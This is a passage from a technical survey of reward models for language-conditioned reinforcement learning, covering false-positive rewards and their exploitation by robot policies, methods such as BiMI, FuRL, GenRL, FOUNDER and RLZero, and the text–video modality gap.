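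Suppose 1% of early trajectories succeed, and the reward model detects 90% of successes but wrongly rewards 5% of failures. Out of 10,000 trajectories, the model rewards 90 of the 100 successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures, so about 85% of the agent's rewards are false. On a test set of 10,000 trajectories in which half succeed, the same model would make 4,500 correct positive judgements and 250 false ones, a precision of 95%. To keep false rewards to 10% of all rewards when only 1% of trajectories succeed, the model could wrongly reward no more than about one failure in a thousand.

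A reward model is a fixed function of its input, so its errors tend to repeat. If it rewards an arm for hovering near a door handle, it will usually do so again, and the agent can learn to hover. If the errors were random, every way of failing would earn a reward 5% of the time and success would earn one 90% of the time, so the agent could still learn the task slowly.

A formula that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use for robot policies shows the effect. Training often maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The best solution changes the probability of each trajectory τ according to its reward r(τ):

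$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

If rewards are 0 or 1 and β is 1/3, each rewarded trajectory becomes about 20 times as likely relative to an unrewarded one. If all 495 false rewards in the example come from repeatable behaviour, success rises from 1% of trajectories to about 9%, while rewarded failures rise from 5% to 47%. As the penalty weakens, these figures approach 15% and 85%. Someone watching only the success rate would see it rise throughout. Real training can end up worse, because the policy can also learn new behaviour that the reward model overrates.

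### BiMI

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI (for "binary mutual information"), makes the reward more cautious in two ways.

The binary part replaces the running total of similarity scores with a single reward of 1 per instruction, which the agent gets only when the score passes a threshold. The agent then moves on to the next instruction, so it can no longer collect reward by staying in place. The researchers set the threshold using correctly matched trajectories and instructions, intending at least 90% of true matches to pass. Read literally, the pseudocode would let only about 10% pass, but the reported recall of 95% to 98% suggests that the experiments did not follow it. Because this procedure uses only true matches, it does not limit how many failures also pass.

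The mutual information part reduces rewards that appear too often. Let p(l) be the share of time steps, in the previous round of training, at which the score for instruction l passed the threshold q̂. With s(τ, l) as the similarity score, the full reward is

$$r(\tau,l)=\max\big(\mathbf{1}[s(\tau,l)\ge\hat q]-p(l),\,0\big)$$

where the bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. If the model finds "climb the ladder" fulfilled at 60% of all steps, the reward for it falls to 0.4. At 5% it is still 0.95. The correction is therefore weak at first and becomes strong only when the agent triggers the reward often, for instance because it has started to exploit an error. It also can't tell an exploited error from a task the agent has rightly learned to do often.

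The scores for Pixl2R show what each part contributed:

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, binary part only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

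BiMI tripled the Minigrid score, mostly because of its binary component. In Crafter, the mutual information component hurt performance, which the researchers attribute to the agent's need to repeat survival tasks such as drinking water. The results for ELLM- were largely similar.

The gains are smaller when compared with exploration alone. BiMI alone never beat DEIR alone. Combining the two was clearly better than DEIR alone only in Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 0.174 to 0.267. The combination was about equal to DEIR in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter. The instructions therefore helped mainly in the game where exploration alone made the least progress, and even there the agents remained far from solving it.

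### FuRL

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, found the same problem with a simulated robot arm. An agent they trained to open a door moved its gripper to where the gripper would be once the door was open, without touching the handle. Their method uses the true task reward, which is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, to correct the reward model during training instead of making it more cautious.

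FuRL leaves the pretrained encoders unchanged and adds a small trainable network to each. The agent's own attempts supply the training data. Whenever a frame o⁻ from a failed attempt scores too close to a frame o⁺ from a successful one, or above it, the loss

$$\ell=\max\big(0,\;r(o^-)-r(o^+)+\delta\big)$$

is positive, and training pushes the two scores apart until they differ by the margin δ. The same loss teaches the model to score later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones. The agent then maximises the true reward plus 0.05 times the corrected similarity score.

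All this requires the agent to succeed once, which it may never do if it is stuck beside the door. Fu and colleagues therefore train a second agent on the true reward alone. The two agents take turns within an episode and learn from a shared store of experience, so the second can move the arm away from places where the first gets stuck. Until an agent succeeds, the method can also rank frames by how closely they resemble a picture of the finished task.

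On ten tasks from Meta-world, a robotics benchmark, agents trained with only the true reward succeeded 37% of the time on average. Adding an uncorrected similarity score from LIV, an encoder built for robotics, lowered this to 28%. Taking turns raised it to 54%, and full FuRL reached 76%. Rocamonde and colleagues' method, which has no access to the true reward, scored 0% on every task. The same approach had taught a humanoid to kneel, but a single image shows a pose more clearly than it shows whether a gripper is holding a handle.

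FuRL failed completely on two tasks that require the arm to grasp an object and move it. When the goal position changed between episodes, its average success rate fell to 64.6%, compared with 49.8% for the true reward alone, and success at pushing an object fell from 80% to 6%. A more basic limit is that FuRL can speed up learning only if someone supplies a correct test of success, because a written instruction alone is not enough.

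### Reward models from 2026

Generative VLMs can follow the order of events better than CLIP, but agents still exploit them. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares how often a reward model reports success with how often the agent succeeds. In that comparison, general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly because agents found behaviour that raised the reported progress without completing the task. The specially trained SOLE-R1 model more often gave rewards too flat or noisy to learn from, so its failures were more like false negatives. All the models missed brief events and gave partial credit when objects were merely close together or lined up. On a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from an uncorrected VLM rose during training although the agent never succeeded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that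 give the same trajectory contradictory rewards when someone paraphrases the instruction.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that policies trained on more accurate reward models were more successful, with a correlation of 0.83. They also made training examples of failure by pairing videos of successful robots with instructions the robots had not carried out, and by cutting videos short. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. But average error treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low, so it can hide the overly high scores that an agent will exploit.

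Luo and colleagues studied a robot that should open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opens the upper one. Their main reward model, Robometer, was built to score robot videos. It looked accurate overall, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, the figure was 54%, close to chance.

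Robometer's published training method ends an episode when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, the prediction crossed this threshold in 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures. The starting policy in the main experiment succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. At those detection rates, it would receive about as many false rewards for opening the wrong drawer as correct rewards for opening the right drawer.

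Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. With the simulator's measure of completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The result carried over to a physical robot arm, where policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% for policies trained on true completion (120 trials per condition). The larger model that Lee and colleagues had trained with mismatched instructions did no better in simulation. It gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95 out of 1, and training on it raised the rates of both.

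The formula for π_β implies that, when training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all the starting policy's attempts. Under Robometer, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32, so both outcomes should have become more common, and both did. Training can therefore make a failure more common even when the reward model scores success highest.

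Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict failures before training. In a block-stacking task, the starting policy chose between two cubes by their position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. They predicted failure in one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced them from 18% to zero in the other two. The check requires someone to label between 120 and 512 attempts by the starting policy, far fewer than the 5,040 attempts in a training run.

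Luo and colleagues' repair works in simulation. After each attempt, the computer puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place and renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new images. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because the drawer has not moved in the new images. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the true reward. The experiments cover only two tasks, and the repair does not correct the reward model. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. They recommend training reward models on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object.

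## GenRL: turning text into video targets despite the gap between their embeddings

GenRL turns a prompt into a short sequence of imagined frames and trains the agent to reproduce it. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) built it from a pretrained video encoder and recordings without rewards or captions. Their main obstacle was the modality gap between text and video embeddings. A network trained only on video embeddings can fail when it receives the embedding of a sentence.

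### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, first described the gap and gave it a simple measure. They embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP, scaled every embedding to length 1, and took the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

where x_i is the embedding of photograph i and y_i that of its caption. The length of Δ was 0.82, on a sphere where no two points are more than 2 apart. The same pattern appeared in models that pair text with videos and with medical images.

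Another measure of the gap is how often a simple classifier can tell from an embedding alone whether it came from an image or a text. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) fine-tuned CLIP with its usual loss, and such a classifier was right 99.98% of the time.

Most of the gap between image and text embeddings lies along a single direction. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, pooled the image and text embeddings of several CLIP and SigLIP encoders and found the direction in which the pooled embeddings vary most. That direction accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. To a first approximation, a text embedding is the matching image embedding plus a constant offset. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*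 (2024) adds a second component to this description, random noise that differs from pair to pair.

### Why contrastive training leaves the gap

Part of the gap exists before training starts. An untrained network maps its inputs into a narrow cone of the embedding space. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between embeddings from a randomly initialised image network. Different random initialisations produce different cones, so the embeddings from two encoders start in different regions.

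Training does not bring the text and image embeddings together. Liang and colleagues trained one CLIP model from scratch in the normal way, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For a second model, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but the gap had grown to 0.75 by the end of training.

A gap can form between two encoders' embeddings even when both encoders process only images. Mager and colleagues gave two encoders the same starting weights and trained both on images of handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, roughly the value that CLIP reaches in training, the encoders' average embeddings were 0.75 apart, compared with 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports a gap that remains when the suspected causes other than the loss are absent, and proposes the name "contrastive gap".

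Mager and colleagues trace the effect to pairs that the encoders cannot rank correctly. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.4 with its own caption and 0.5 with a wrong one. At a temperature of 0.01, with only these two captions in the batch, the loss for the image is about 10. If the similarities move to 0.445 and 0.455, the wrong caption still scores higher, but the loss falls to about 1.3. Training can therefore lower the loss by making all captions almost equally similar to the image, without correcting the mistake. The captions then form a tight cluster some distance from the image. At a temperature of 1, the same change would lower the loss only from 0.74 to 0.70.

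This account fits a simulation by Liang and colleagues, in which the loss stopped favouring a gap once they removed the mismatched pairs. But the cause is not settled, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposals, including too little training and biased information in the training data.

Raising the temperature closes the gap but makes matching images to captions much less accurate. When Mager and colleagues raised it to 0.70 while fine-tuning CLIP, the distance was 0.02 instead of 0.88, but the right caption came first for only 49.7% of images instead of 75.8%. They got a better result by changing the loss to also compare images with images and texts with texts, which reduced the distance to 0.12 and kept accuracy at 75.8%. But this requires retraining the encoders, and GenRL uses an existing one, InternVideo2, unchanged.

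### The world model and the connector

GenRL learns from recordings of five simulated settings: a two-legged Walker, a Cheetah, a four-legged Quadruped, a Stickman with arms, and a robot arm in a kitchen. Each dataset contains roughly 2 to 4 million 64×64-pixel images and the agent's actions. Some recordings come from an exploration algorithm and the rest from agents learning particular tasks, such as running.

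From these recordings GenRL first learns a world model. An encoder compresses each image x_t into a latent state s_t, a compact code from which a decoder can redraw the image. A recurrent network keeps a running summary h_t of earlier states and actions, and from this summary a predictor estimates the next latent state. Training minimises

$$\sum_t\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s_t\mid x_t)\,\|\,p(s_t\mid h_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\big]\Big)$$

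where q is the encoder's distribution over latent states and p stands for the model's predictions. The KL divergence D_KL is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. The first term therefore penalises bad predictions of the next state, and the second penalises bad reconstructions of the image. After training, the model no longer needs images. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state, and by repeating this step it can imagine a whole trajectory. The agent practises in these imagined trajectories and never acts in the simulator during training.

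A second network, the connector, links the video encoder to the world model. For any eight-frame clip in the recordings, InternVideo2 produces one embedding, and the world model's encoder produces eight latent states. The connector learns to predict the eight states from the embedding. This training needs no text because each clip supplies both the embedding and the states to predict. With the decoder attached, the connector is a small video generator for that one environment. RLZero later reused this generator.

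### The aligner

At test time, the input is the embedding of a prompt, which lies on the other side of the modality gap. With captioned clips, one could train a network to translate text embeddings into video embeddings, but such data rarely exist for robots and simulated bodies. Mazzaglia and colleagues trained a translator, the aligner, without them. They take a video embedding e, add random noise ε, and train a network f to recover the original:

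$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\big\|e-f(e+\varepsilon)\big\|^2$$

The network f is meant to treat a text embedding as a noisy video embedding and move it to a nearby point where real video embeddings lie.

A short calculation shows what this can achieve. Squared error is lowest when the output is the average of all the video embeddings that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and the recordings contain N equally common embeddings e_i of length 1. For an input y, the best output is then

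$$f^*(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,e_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(y\cdot e_i/\sigma^2)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(y\cdot e_j/\sigma^2)}$$

The weights have the same form as the probabilities in CLIP's training loss, with σ² as the temperature. An ideal aligner would therefore replace a prompt with a blend of the recorded clips that the encoder scores as most similar to it. This can move the prompt across the gap between text and video embeddings, but can't correct the encoder when the wrong clips score highest.

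Earlier methods added noise to the inputs of the main network instead. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, for example, first removes the gap and then trains on noisy embeddings. Mazzaglia and colleagues preferred a separate aligner because it lets the connector learn from clean embeddings, which makes the connector more accurate when the prompt is a video. It also lets them change the noise level without retraining the connector.

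### Matching the target

For each prompt, the aligner and connector produce a target sequence of latent states, and the agent learns to match it. If s_t is a state in the agent's imagined trajectory and ŝ_t the corresponding target state, the reward is

$$r_t=\cos\big(g(s_{t+1}),\,g(\hat s_{t+1})\big)$$

where g is the first layer of the world model's decoder. The researchers had considered the KL divergence between the two distributions, but the cosine made learning faster and more stable. This cosine compares two states of the same world model, so no modality gap lies between them.

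The agent and the target may start from different positions. Suppose the Stickman is lying on the ground and the prompt asks it to run. The target shows running from its first frame, and getting up may take longer than the eight frames that InternVideo2 can process. Comparing the two sequences step by step from the start would match a figure still getting up with one in mid-stride. GenRL therefore slides the first eight target states along the agent's imagined trajectory and finds the position where they match best. If the best match starts at step 6, GenRL compares every earlier step with the first target state, then compares the two sequences step by step from step 6 onwards.

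Pretraining takes about five days on a single graphics card for each environment. Learning a policy for a new prompt then takes less than five hours. The system can also generate its own starting states, so it needs no recordings at this stage, though performance drops slightly.

### Results on tasks from the recordings

Mazzaglia and colleagues report tests on 35 tasks, although their list of prompts has 34 entries. They deliberately included 14 of the tasks in the recordings. A score of 0 matches an agent acting at random, and a score of 1 matches an expert trained on the true reward. Each score below is an average over ten training runs.

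| Task | TD3 | Reversed connector | GenRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped running | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Cheetah running | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Stickman running | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Opening the microwave | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Switching on the light | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Switching on the burner | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

TD3 is a standard algorithm that here learns directly from the recordings. Its reward is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the latest eight frames. It was the best of the methods without a world model, and no method that used single images, as VLM-RM does, averaged above 0.33. The reversed connector uses the same world model as GenRL but works in the opposite direction, predicting a video embedding from each imagined state. Its reward is the cosine similarity between that embedding and the prompt.

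Generating a target therefore accounts for about a quarter of GenRL's advantage over TD3. Replacing TD3 with a world model and an ordinary cosine reward raised the average by 0.29, and switching from that reward to GenRL's targets added 0.10.

GenRL's performance also depends a good deal on which recordings it learns from. When the researchers compared training on parts of the Walker data with training on all of it, the full mixture worked best, followed by the exploration data alone. Recordings of running were more useful for other tasks than recordings of walking or standing. An agent trained only on recordings of standing could still learn to lie down or sit, but not much else.

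### Why the gap breaks the connector but hardly affects a cosine reward

The researchers removed the aligner from GenRL and, in a separate test, added it to the two systems that use a cosine reward:

| System | Without aligner | With aligner |
|---|---|---|
| GenRL | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Reversed connector | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| TD3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

GenRL fails without the aligner, while the others do about as well with the raw text embedding. Sharma and Saxena's way of splitting up a similarity score helps to explain this. Let v be a vector of length 1 along the gap. Write the text embedding as t = t_⊥ + β_t v and a video embedding as x = x_⊥ + β_x v, where the parts marked ⊥ are at a right angle to v. Then

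$$x\cdot t=x_\perp\cdot t_\perp+\beta_x\beta_t$$

The prompt stays the same throughout training, so β_t is fixed. If β_x is also the same for every video, the last term adds the same amount to every score, so only the first term affects the ranking of the videos. Moving the text embedding along v changes the added amount but not the ranking. Rescaling the embedding to length 1 afterwards multiplies every score by the same positive number, which also preserves the ranking. If episodes have a fixed length, neither change to the reward affects which policy is best.

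For example, let the third coordinate be the direction of the gap. A video of running has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6), a video of standing has (0, 0.8, 0.6), and the text "running" has (0.8, 0, −0.6). The text scores 0.28 with the running video and −0.36 with the standing one. Moving the text across the gap to (0.8, 0, 0.6) raises these scores to 1 and 0.36. Both scores rise by 0.72, so the running video still leads by 0.64.

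The ranking can change if the videos differ along the gap. A video of someone jogging slowly, at (0.76, 0.41, 0.5), scores 0.31 with the original text and ranks above the true match. With the corrected text, it scores 0.91 and ranks second. The larger β_t is, the more such differences affect the scores. This agrees with *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026), which proves that a larger gap makes retrieval less stable under small changes to the embeddings.

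Real encoders come close to the harmless case but don't quite reach it. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) describes the gap as roughly constant and at a right angle to the directions in which the embeddings vary. In Sharma and Saxena's retrieval tests, however, the first term alone reproduced only 83.5% of the ordering. In GenRL's ablation, the aligner's average effect was near zero, but it raised TD3's score on the Cheetah tasks from 0.31 to 0.77 and slightly lowered the scores for the Walker and the kitchen, so it did change the reward for some tasks.

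The connector has to produce a particular sequence of states rather than rank candidates, so a shift in its input matters even if the shift is the same for every prompt. Adding an offset d to an embedding e changes the output of the network's first layer from We to We + Wd, where W is the layer's weight matrix. The layers that follow are nonlinear, so the extra term can switch units on or off, with different effects for different prompts. The connector has only received video embeddings during training, so training doesn't constrain what it produces from the shifted ones.

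Some networks are less sensitive to the gap. *I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022) trained models on text embeddings and tested them on image embeddings. Adding a constant vector to the training embeddings did little harm unless the vector was very large. The damage from a gap therefore depends on the network that takes the embedding as input, and the ablation shows that it is severe for GenRL's connector.

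### Misread prompts and decoded targets

Mazzaglia and colleagues tuned their prompts to InternVideo2. They used "spider running fast" to make the Quadruped run, "running like a quadruped" for the Cheetah, and "praying" to make the Walker sit on its knees. They found that the encoders were biased towards human actions, so naming the kind of body sometimes helped. Words such as "fast" and "clean" helped to specify the style of movement. GenRL's average of 0.80 came from carefully chosen wording, whereas VLM-RM's results came from untuned prompts, so a newcomer's first attempt with GenRL may do worse than that average.

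Prompts are easier to tune with GenRL than with a cosine reward. The connector outputs a sequence of latent states, which the decoder can turn into pictures before any policy training begins. If they show the wrong movement, the user can change the prompt immediately. With a cosine reward, the user would often have to train an agent for hours to find out which behaviour the prompt rewards.

Decoding the targets can expose several kinds of error. For tasks that end in a fixed position, such as switching on a light, the targets often kept moving slightly. Mazzaglia and colleagues blame this for GenRL's weaker results on some kitchen tasks. A one-frame target would avoid the problem, but they kept the same length for all tasks for simplicity.

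In Minecraft, the decoded targets were blurred but showed the right kind of landscape. That might be enough for "navigate to a beach" but probably not for "attack a zombie". A larger model added some detail but did not solve the problem. The world model had trouble reconstructing Minecraft's complex images in general, so the blur could come from it as well as from how the prompt was interpreted.

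Some errors remain even when the user can see the target. InternVideo2 doesn't reliably distinguish forward flips from backward ones. A decoded target would show which way the body turns, but rewording the prompt can't help much if the embedding barely records the direction. The researchers accepted flips in both directions, so a high score for the prompt "doing backflips" doesn't show that the Walker flipped backwards.

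When asked to open a double-door cabinet in the kitchen, the arm reached for it but did not open it. The recordings probably contained no example of that cabinet opening, so the world model had no data on what happens when the arm pulls the door. Fixing this would require more varied recordings rather than a better prompt.

### FOUNDER: one goal state and a measure of time

A correct target can still lead to the wrong behaviour, because the agent earns reward for looking like the target. In *FOUNDER*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reran GenRL and found that its arm might wave near the light switch without turning the light on. Their system, also called FOUNDER, keeps GenRL's aligner and uses a similar world model, but changes the target and the reward.

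FOUNDER maps the prompt to a single goal state. GenRL's latent states each describe one image, while FOUNDER's goal state also includes the world model's summary of what happened before. The goal state can therefore distinguish a running body from one standing still in the same pose. The mapping network learns from recorded clips, much as GenRL's connector does, but must also preserve enough information to reconstruct the clip's embedding.

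The reward is the negative of the estimated time needed to reach the goal. To learn this estimate, a network D receives two states z_t and z_{t+c} from the same recording, c steps apart, and training reduces the error

$$\Big(D(z_t,z_{t+c})-\frac{c}{T}\Big)^2$$

where T is the length of the recorded sequence. If T is 50, two states that are 10 steps apart should get a distance of 0.2. For pairs from different recordings, the network learns to output 1, the maximum. These labels are crude. Two recordings can pass through nearly the same state, and an agent that wanders will take longer between two states than necessary. Still, the measure takes into account whether an action makes progress, which visual similarity can miss.

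The largest differences appeared on tasks that require movement. Wang and colleagues tested a version of FOUNDER that used cosine similarity to the goal state as its reward. At first the agents ran or walked fairly well. As training continued, the cosine reward rose while the true score fell. By the end, the agents moved their limbs as if running but stayed almost in place. On the Walker's walking task, this version scored 0.19, compared to 0.94 with the time-based reward.

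Over 19 tasks, FOUNDER averaged 0.81, GenRL 0.60 and the reversed connector 0.57. The improvement depended on combining the two changes. FOUNDER with a cosine reward averaged 0.52, and GenRL with a time-based reward averaged 0.59.

The gap between 0.81 and 0.60 may overstate the difference between the methods. The researchers gave FOUNDER some new prompts, such as "running fast clean like a quadruped spider", but kept the original ones for GenRL. GenRL also scored 0 on the light switch in this rerun, compared with 0.46 in its own paper. Its lead over the reversed connector shrank from 0.10 to 0.03 on the new mix of tasks.

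Wang and colleagues also compared each system's reward with the true reward on seven of the movement tasks. The correlation was 0.54 for FOUNDER, 0.40 for the reversed connector and 0.12 for GenRL. When they treated the rewards as judgements of success or failure, FOUNDER had no false positives, while about half of GenRL's positives were false. FOUNDER missed 53% of the successes, and 98% of them when the task was to make the Walker stand, yet the agent learned to stand as well as the expert. A reward can therefore miss most successes by this test and still guide learning, which fits Huang and colleagues' view that false positives do more harm than missed successes.

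Both systems also accept a short video instead of text as the prompt, so the modality gap can't explain a failure in that case. When Wang and colleagues prompted the Cheetah agent with a video of the Walker or the Stickman running or flipping, GenRL failed and FOUNDER succeeded. GenRL had reproduced the look of the video without carrying the movement over to a different body. But when the prompt was footage of a person standing up with raised hands, GenRL scored higher on the Cheetah's standing task, with 1.05 to FOUNDER's 0.77.

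In Minecraft, FOUNDER did better than GenRL on three of five tasks and about the same on the other two. Like GenRL, it can connect a prompt only to things that appear in its recordings, and Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on short tasks.

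## RLZero: from a sentence to a policy without further training

Sikchi and colleagues released a first version of the RLZero paper in 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. GenRL and FOUNDER train a new policy for every prompt. RLZero keeps GenRL's video generator but replaces this training with a calculation that selects one of many pretrained policies. This takes about 25 seconds, compared with three to five hours for GenRL. The calculation is fast because it reduces the whole video to one average, which also causes several of RLZero's limits.

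### From generated frames to real states

The generator turns the prompt into 32 small frames. RLZero's policies work with states (joint positions and velocities), which a picture doesn't contain. RLZero therefore looks up each generated frame in its recordings of the agent, where every image comes with the state in which the simulator rendered it. SigLIP embeds the images, and for generated frame t the computer picks the recorded moment j with the highest cosine similarity:

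$$j_t=\arg\max_j\ \cos\big(\mathcal E(o_{j-k:j}),\,\mathcal E(i_{t-k:t})\big)$$

Here i stands for the generated frames, o for the recorded ones and 𝓔 for the encoder. The subscripts mean that the method compares short stacks of frames, usually three or five, because a single image doesn't show movement. Both sides are images, so the modality gap between text and video doesn't affect this step.

After the lookup, the target contains only states that the agent's body has been in. The sequence may still be impossible, because consecutive states can come from different recordings, with no action that leads from one to the next. This rules out replaying the recorded actions.

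The recordings come from an exploration algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar states. Sikchi and colleagues collected 5 million transitions each for GenRL's Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, and 10 million for the Stickman. The Stickman has more joints to control than the Walker or Cheetah, and exploration produced few meaningful movements for it. The researchers therefore added 2 million transitions from agents trained with an ordinary reward function on tasks such as running. RLZero doesn't use those rewards, but the Stickman data would have been poorer without them.

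### Successor measures and the vector z

To choose a policy by calculation, RLZero needs a description of where each policy goes that doesn't depend on any particular reward. The successor measure provides this. For a policy π, a current state s, a first action a and a set of states X, it is

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,X)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_{t+1}\in X\}\Big]$$

This is the expected number of future time steps in X, with later steps counting for less. RLZero uses γ = 0.98, so no set can have a measure above 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. If a policy keeps the body kneeling from the eleventh step onwards, the set of kneeling states has a measure of 0.98¹⁰ · 50, or about 41.

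The expected return follows by multiplying the measure of each state by its reward and adding up:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

With a reward of 1 for kneeling and 0 for everything else, the policy in the example has a return of about 41. If someone later rewards standing instead, the same measure gives the new return without further training.

A behaviour foundation model compresses the measure, because storing it for every policy and every pair of states would be impossible. It gives each state a feature vector φ(s), with 128 entries in RLZero, and is limited to rewards of the form r_z(s) = φ(s)·z. Each vector z defines a reward and a policy π_z meant to maximise it. During pretraining, a single policy network takes z as an extra input and learns to act well for many sampled values of z. Multiplying z by a positive number rescales the reward without changing the best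 policy, so on their project page Sikchi and colleagues picture the policies as points on a sphere.

RLZero uses a version called the forward-backward representation. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026), which builds on a later model of this kind, gives its basic approximation as

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}\varphi(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where ρ is the distribution of states in the recordings. The vector F depends on where the agent starts and what it does, and φ on where it might end up.

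Given a reward function r, the model needs the z whose reward r_z comes closest to it. This is a linear regression over the recorded states:

$$z_r=\arg\min_z\mathbb E_\rho\big[(r(s)-\varphi(s)\cdot z)^2\big]=\mathbb E_\rho\big[\varphi\varphi^{\top}\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb E_\rho\big[\varphi(s)\,r(s)\big]$$

If the matrix in the last expression is the identity, z_r is the average of the features weighted by the reward. Pretraining includes a penalty that pushes the matrix towards the identity. Substituting the forward-backward approximation into the formula for Q gives Q ≈ F·𝔼_ρ[φr], which contains the same weighted average.

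When the features can't reproduce the reward exactly, the regression may lead to a bad policy. Suppose there is one feature, φ, and 100 recorded states. Of these, 99 have φ = 1 and a reward of 0.5, while one has φ = 0.5 and a reward of 1. The regression gives z = 50/99.25, or about 0.504. The reconstructed reward is then 0.504 for the common states and 0.252 for the rare one, so the policy will avoid the state with the highest true reward. Any negative z would rank the states correctly, but the regression doesn't return one because the squared error would be larger.

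In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by starting from the regression's answer and then adjusting z to raise the reconstructed rewards of good states above those of bad ones. The adjustment improved results on 18 of 20 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes the Walker and Cheetah, and on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with frequent rewards. But it needs a reward function to identify the good states, and RLZero has only a list of states to imitate.

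### Imitation by averaging features

Sikchi and colleagues measure the mismatch between the policy's state distribution ρ^π and the target's, ρ^E, by the KL divergence and split it into two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^\pi\|\rho^E)=-\,\mathbb E_{\rho^\pi}[\nu(s)]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^\pi\|\rho),\qquad \nu(s)=\log\frac{\rho^E(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

Minimising the first term is ordinary reinforcement learning with ν as the reward. This reward is positive for states more common in the target than in the recordings, and negative for states less common. The second term penalises the policy for visiting states in proportions that differ from those in the recordings.

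Several approximations lead from here to the rule that RLZero uses. Sikchi and colleagues first replace the second term with the divergence between state-action pairs, D_KL(ρ^π(s,a)‖ρ(s,a)), which is at least as large. The sum is then an upper bound on the mismatch:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^\pi\|\rho^E)\le-\,\mathbb E_{\rho^\pi}[\nu(s)]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^\pi(s,a)\|\rho(s,a)\big)$$

RLZero then omits the divergence, on the grounds that a model pretrained on the recordings can only produce behaviour that the recorded actions support. This leaves a reward, ν, which the weighted average turns into a vector, z = 𝔼_ρ[ν(s)φ(s)].

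Estimating ν would still require training a discriminator, a network that learns to tell target states from recorded ones, for every prompt. To avoid this, Sikchi and colleagues use the ratio ρ^E/ρ as the reward instead of its logarithm. They adopt this shortcut from Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, who used behaviour foundation models to imitate a few demonstrations almost instantly. The recordings' distribution now cancels:

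$$z=\mathbb E_\rho\Big[\frac{\rho^E(s)}{\rho(s)}\,\varphi(s)\Big]=\mathbb E_{\rho^E}[\varphi(s)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi(s_i)$$

The vector z is simply the average feature vector of the n target states, and computing it requires no training at all.

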